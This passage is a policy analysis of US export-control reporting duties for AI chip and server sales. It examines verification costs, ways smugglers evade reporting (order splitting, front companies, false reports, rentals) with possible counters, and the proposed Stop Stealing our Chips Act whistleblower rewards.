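If checking a customer is expensive, a seller may decide to stop serving that kind of customer. Suppose a check costs $5,000 whatever the size of the order, and the seller earns a margin of 5%:

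| Order | Price | Seller's margin | Share of margin spent on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card | $40,000 | $2,000 | 250% |
| 2 servers | $532,000 | $26,600 | 19% |
| 200 servers | $53.2 million | $2.66 million | 0.2% |

A seller would lose money on a single card if checking the buyer cost more than the profit, so a university laboratory in Thailand might find that nobody will sell it one. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms for the same reason. Sellers would still want a smuggler's order for 200 servers, because the check would cost almost nothing compared with the profit.

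Routine notifications should rarely lead sellers to turn away legitimate customers, since reporting a sale costs $12.50 to $153 a server in the earlier comparison. Suspicious-order reports are more likely to, especially if BIS punishes sellers for customers who turn out to be smugglers. A cautious distributor could then decide not to sell to new companies in Malaysia. The honest companies among them would have to buy from less careful resellers or rent from an American cloud company.

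BIS's rules already favour established companies. In the January 2025 foundry rule, BIS named 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and Sony. Foundries file no quarterly reports about these companies. Under the five-country condition, only American-owned buyers avoid the wait for a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association had objected to a similar preference in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it thought would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers.

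There are good security reasons for treating known companies differently, but newcomers need a way to become known. BIS could let any buyer apply for verification and let every seller rely on the result for a year. The Thai laboratory would then need one check instead of one from each supplier, and a seller could afford to sell it a single card. BIS would have to pay for the inspections, and smugglers would try to get verified too.

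## How could the duties be evaded, and what would counter that?

Public indictments and policy papers already describe most of the ways a smuggler could evade a reporting duty. Each method has a counter, though some counters need staff or evidence that BIS does not have.

### Orders below the threshold

A rule that exempts small sales gives smugglers a reason to buy in small amounts. Grunewald and Fist report that most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists had interviewed said they worked with multiple distributors, so no single distributor would see how much they bought in total.

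Treating related buyers as one buyer would help counter order splitting, but not when the orders go to different makers. Each maker can add up only its own sales, and BIS can't add up sales that nobody has reported. If the threshold is 100 servers and four related companies each buy 90 from a different maker, BIS receives no reports.

Having no threshold for new customers would be simpler. The exemption saves honest firms very little, since a small reseller in the earlier cost example spent $153 a server on reporting. Even for a single $40,000 card, three hours of typing would cost about $300, or 0.75% of the price. BIS would get many more reports, but software can store them until somebody needs them.

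BIS would also have to decide which buyers are related. Shared ownership is a poor test because owners can hide their stakes. A shared data centre, payer or contact person is harder to disguise, though unrelated tenants of the same data centre would sometimes look related.

Section 764.2(h) of the EAR already forbids transactions intended to evade the rules, which should cover someone who splits an order to avoid a report. But intent is hard to prove, because four legitimate orders for 90 servers look the same as a large order that was split.

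### Buyers with a false story

In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. They had formed it 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later exported. According to Morrison Foerster, the company allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients and sold to companies with no apparent equipment for using the chips. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

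A seller can counter this by checking the buyer's ownership and site before shipping. ALX's incorporation date alone would have been a reason to ask the company more questions.

An established company is harder to catch. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company can have a long history, known owners and a plausible use for AI. But if those chips were in eight-chip servers, they would have needed about 11 megawatts of power, so a seller might have learned more by asking where they would run than by looking up the shareholders.

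A site check establishes only what was there on one day, and the owner can move the servers a week later. Rehman points to nuclear inspections as the model for surprise visits, but such visits require inspectors nearby, and BIS has 25 people overseas.

### Sellers who file false reports

If a sales manager hides the real customer, BIS could catch the lie by requiring a report from the buyer and comparing it with the seller's. This works when only one side is lying. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that insiders at the seller cooperated with the buyer, so the two reports would probably have matched. BIS would have needed a third report from someone with no stake in the sale, such as the operator of the data centre.

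Audits can also find a false report. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* lists regular audits of distributors' sales data among the steps that Grunewald and Fist recommend to chip companies. An auditor can start with a simple calculation:

opening stock + purchases − reported sales = closing stock

A distributor that started the year with 50 servers, bought 400 and reported selling 300 should have 150 left. If the auditor counts 90, the distributor has to explain the other 60. But the auditor can't detect a false customer this way, because a server sold to a front company leaves the stock just as one sold to a lawful customer does. The auditor also has to visit some of the customers, and the distributor shouldn't choose which ones. The distributor shouldn't choose the auditor either, given the allegation that a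 Super Micro manager arranged for a "friendly" one.

### Firms that would rather not know

A duty to report what a firm knows gives the firm a reason to know less. Suppose a seller has a $10 million order on which it would earn $500,000, and 2% of such orders come from smugglers. A check costs $5,000 and always exposes a smuggler, in which case the seller loses the sale. On average, checking costs:

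$5,000 + 2% × $500,000 = $15,000

A seller that doesn't check keeps every sale but risks a penalty of up to $20 million. On average, not checking costs:

2% × $20 million × chance of a penalty = $400,000 × chance of a penalty

The seller saves money by not checking unless BIS would penalise at least 3.75% of the bad sales, or 7.5% if the penalty is $10 million. Making checks cheaper would not remove the incentive to skip them, because two-thirds of the cost of checking comes from the lost sale.

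The chance of a penalty also depends on what the seller knew. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge, but BIS needs evidence of it, such as an email telling staff not to ask about end use. A firm whose staff never discuss the subject leaves much less evidence, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to penalise firms without such evidence.

One counter is a "reason to know" standard that holds a firm responsible for what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the same facts. The rule would have to define the phrase, because the EAR currently treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "knowledge", and without a new definition the old standard could still apply.

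Even a proper "reason to know" standard depends on the facts the seller had, so a seller may be able to evade it by asking buyers nothing. BIS would therefore also need penalties for not asking. It could list the questions a seller must ask every buyer of AI servers, such as where the servers will run and who supplies the power. It could then fine a seller whose files lack the answers, without having to show that any server had gone missing.

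In December 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made a narrower recommendation, that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they failed to investigate red flags sufficiently and a violation followed. Under that approach, a careless seller would not face such a charge until someone discovered the smuggling.

Some sellers will ask fixed questions without reading the answers, and smugglers will prepare convincing ones. But a broad "reason to know" standard would lead nervous firms to report customers they don't really suspect. A short list of questions, with fines for sellers that skip any, seems the better place to start because honest firms can tell when they have complied.

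### Resellers who never report

A server maker can require its distributor to report every sale and to put the same requirement in its contract with the next buyer. Morrison Foerster recommends that contracts also include audit rights, grounds for suspending deliveries, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. Grunewald and Fist suggest banning customers from reselling chips at all.

These clauses become less reliable with each sale. If four sellers in five pass them on, only about 51% of servers (0.8³) are still covered after three sales. The maker can sue the distributor that left out the clause, but it has no contract with the company that now has the server. A complete ban on resale would hurt honest owners who want to sell old machines, so the contract could instead let them sell to any buyer the maker has approved.

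Cutting off a reseller's supply is the stronger threat, but smugglers who use several distributors can afford to lose one.

BIS has shown that it can penalise a transfer that takes place entirely abroad. In January 2026 it reached a $1.5 million settlement with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a foundry on the Entity List. That company had a business to protect, but some shell companies can ignore a fine, so BIS still has to rely on the last honest seller to refuse their orders.

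### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer that can't buy servers may rent them, and a duty on sales doesn't cover rentals. BIS now requires licences for large rentals under § 744.24, and according to Shepardson and Freifeld, the December 2026 defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Routine reports from operators could cover smaller rentals, though customers could still conceal their identity by renting through a middleman.

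The United States would still be better off if customers rented chips instead of smuggling them, because an operator can close a customer's account. But closing the account does not recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

### Rewards for people inside the firm

When a firm's managers are part of the scheme, the firm will not report it, but an employee might. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create a programme to pay people who report export violations, whether or not they are American. They could report through a secure website, or anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS could ask for their names before paying them. Anyone seeking a reward would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

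BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, would have to open an investigation. It would update the informant at least every 90 days. An employee who lost a job for reporting could sue for reinstatement and twice the lost pay.

If the information led to a fine, the reward would be 10% to 30% of the amount collected. In July 2025, for example, a US chip-design software company agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty over exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Someone whose tip led to that penalty could have received $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

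The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC pays the same percentages in cases with sanctions above $1 million, as the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains. From 2011 to September 2024, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Annual totals have varied widely since then, as Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, records:

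| Fiscal year | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million |

Grunewald and Fist write that the programme has helped the SEC collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. That range roughly matches the percentages, since $2.2 billion is 30% of $7.3 billion and 10% of $22 billion. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, puts the figure at more than $6 billion over the past decade. IAPS's *Issue Brief* also mentions research that found less fraud in financial reporting after the programme began, but describes the programme's effects on lawbreaking as understudied.

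The chip programme would probably work less well against the sellers who are hardest to reach. The SEC mostly deals with companies that have money in the United States. If BIS fines a shell company in Malaysia $20 million and collects nothing, the informant gets nothing either. IAPS acknowledges this problem but still expects the programme to be useful, because many large server makers and distributors are American or have substantial business there.

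Seizures may be a bigger gap in the reward programme than IAPS's brief suggests. The Senate's text lists forfeited property among the results the programme is meant to reward, but its award clause mentions only fines. An employee whose tip let agents seize $30 million of servers might therefore get no reward unless BIS also collected a fine.

The text also limits rewards for compliance staff and internal auditors, the people most likely to notice a problem. With some exceptions, they can't receive a reward for what they learn in those jobs until 120 days after they have raised it inside the company. That is much longer than the busiest stretch of the alleged Super Micro scheme, which lasted about three weeks. The text waives the wait if the employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, and the Super Micro allegations might well meet that condition.

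Payment is less certain than under the SEC's programme, which will matter to employees deciding whether to risk their careers by reporting. The SEC's statute directs it to reward eligible people, whereas the Commerce Department "may" do so. Even the SEC can be slow or strict. It denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

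Rewards could also conflict with a reporting duty. Only information new to the Commerce Department would qualify, so an employee would get nothing if the firm reported first. That encourages the firm to file promptly, but also encourages the employee to contact BIS before telling a manager. The SEC's programme reduces this problem by paying people whose companies report themselves after an internal complaint. The Senate's text has no such clause and should probably add one.

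The Georgia and Singapore investigations both began with anonymous tips, and nobody has said publicly that either informant expected payment. IAPS takes the Singapore tip as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. That may be right, but the informant could also have been a competitor.

Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, already allows these lawsuits. According to Grunewald and Fist's figures, as reported by Export Compliance Daily, they made up about 70% of cases under that law in 2022 and brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered. An informant could sue even if BIS was too busy to investigate, but would have the same difficulty collecting from a shell company.

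A House committee approved its version of the Act 43 to 1 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The Senate passed its bill unanimously in May (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, when whistleblower.law published *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It was not among the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld described in the defence bill, and it had apparently not become law by 8 December.

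### Does a duty help if smugglers ignore it?

Reports from honest firms can help BIS find smugglers by narrowing its search. Suppose makers have reported selling 100,000 servers in a region, and smugglers have sent 3,000 of them to China. BIS asks the current owners to confirm what they have, and honest owners do so for 90% of the other 97,000.

| What the smugglers do | Diverted servers among the unconfirmed | Diverted servers among the confirmed |
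|---|---|---|
| Ignore the request | 3,000 of 12,700 (24%) | None of 87,300 |
| Falsely confirm half | 1,500 of 11,200 (13%) | 1,500 of 88,800 (2%) |
| Falsely confirm all | None of 9,700 | 3,000 of 90,300 (3%) |

Without the reports, 3% of the servers an inspector picked at random would be diverted ones. If the smugglers stay silent, the share rises to 24% among unconfirmed servers. But if they falsely confirm every diverted server, inspectors who check only unconfirmed servers will find only honest owners who neglected to confirm theirs. BIS would therefore have to inspect some confirmed servers as well.

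A smuggler who files a false report commits a separate offence. To convict someone of illegally exporting servers to China, prosecutors have to prove where the servers went, and much of the evidence is in China. To prove that a report was false, they only have to show that the servers weren't at the reported location and that whoever filed the report knew this. An inspector who finds an empty hall at the reported site, in Johor for example, can establish the first point. The maximum sentence for lying to a federal agency is generally five years, compared with 20 for a wilful export violation, but the lesser charge may deter people more because prosecutors are more likely to secure a conviction.

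This would not have stopped everyone. The New York shipping company in the Houston case allegedly filed false export declarations for weeks, although doing so was already a crime. A stand-in director in Malaysia may never face an American court.

Established intermediaries, such as freight forwarders or data-centre operators, have more to lose, so they might keep quiet about a strange shipment but refuse to sign a false statement about it. The smuggler would then have to find a less scrupulous partner, who would probably charge more.

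Some evidence supports the contrary view, that there are plenty of such partners and the duty mostly shifts the trade elsewhere. ALX's founders set up a company within 20 days of the rule change. After Western governments restricted sales to Russia, shipments of American chips to Russia from China rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, according to customs data that Grunewald and Fist cite. Demand for smuggled AI chips was also strong. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two had been trained on Chinese chips. If Malaysian distributors had to report, smugglers could turn to sellers in countries where BIS has no officers.

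A duty can still reduce smuggling even if much of the trade moves to other routes. If it closes a route that carries 10,000 chips a year and 7,000 of them take another route, China gets 3,000 fewer. AI servers are also harder to reroute than ordinary chips because few companies make them, and a duty on those companies applies whichever country the smuggler chooses. The whole trade is therefore unlikely to move to other routes if the makers report every sale, but this is quite possible if the duty applies only to certain countries.

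Prices and delivery times could help show whether a reporting duty reduces smuggling or only moves it to other routes. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. If a reporting duty made smuggling harder, buyers in China should have to pay more and wait longer. If one route closed and neither prices nor delivery times changed, smugglers would probably have switched to another.
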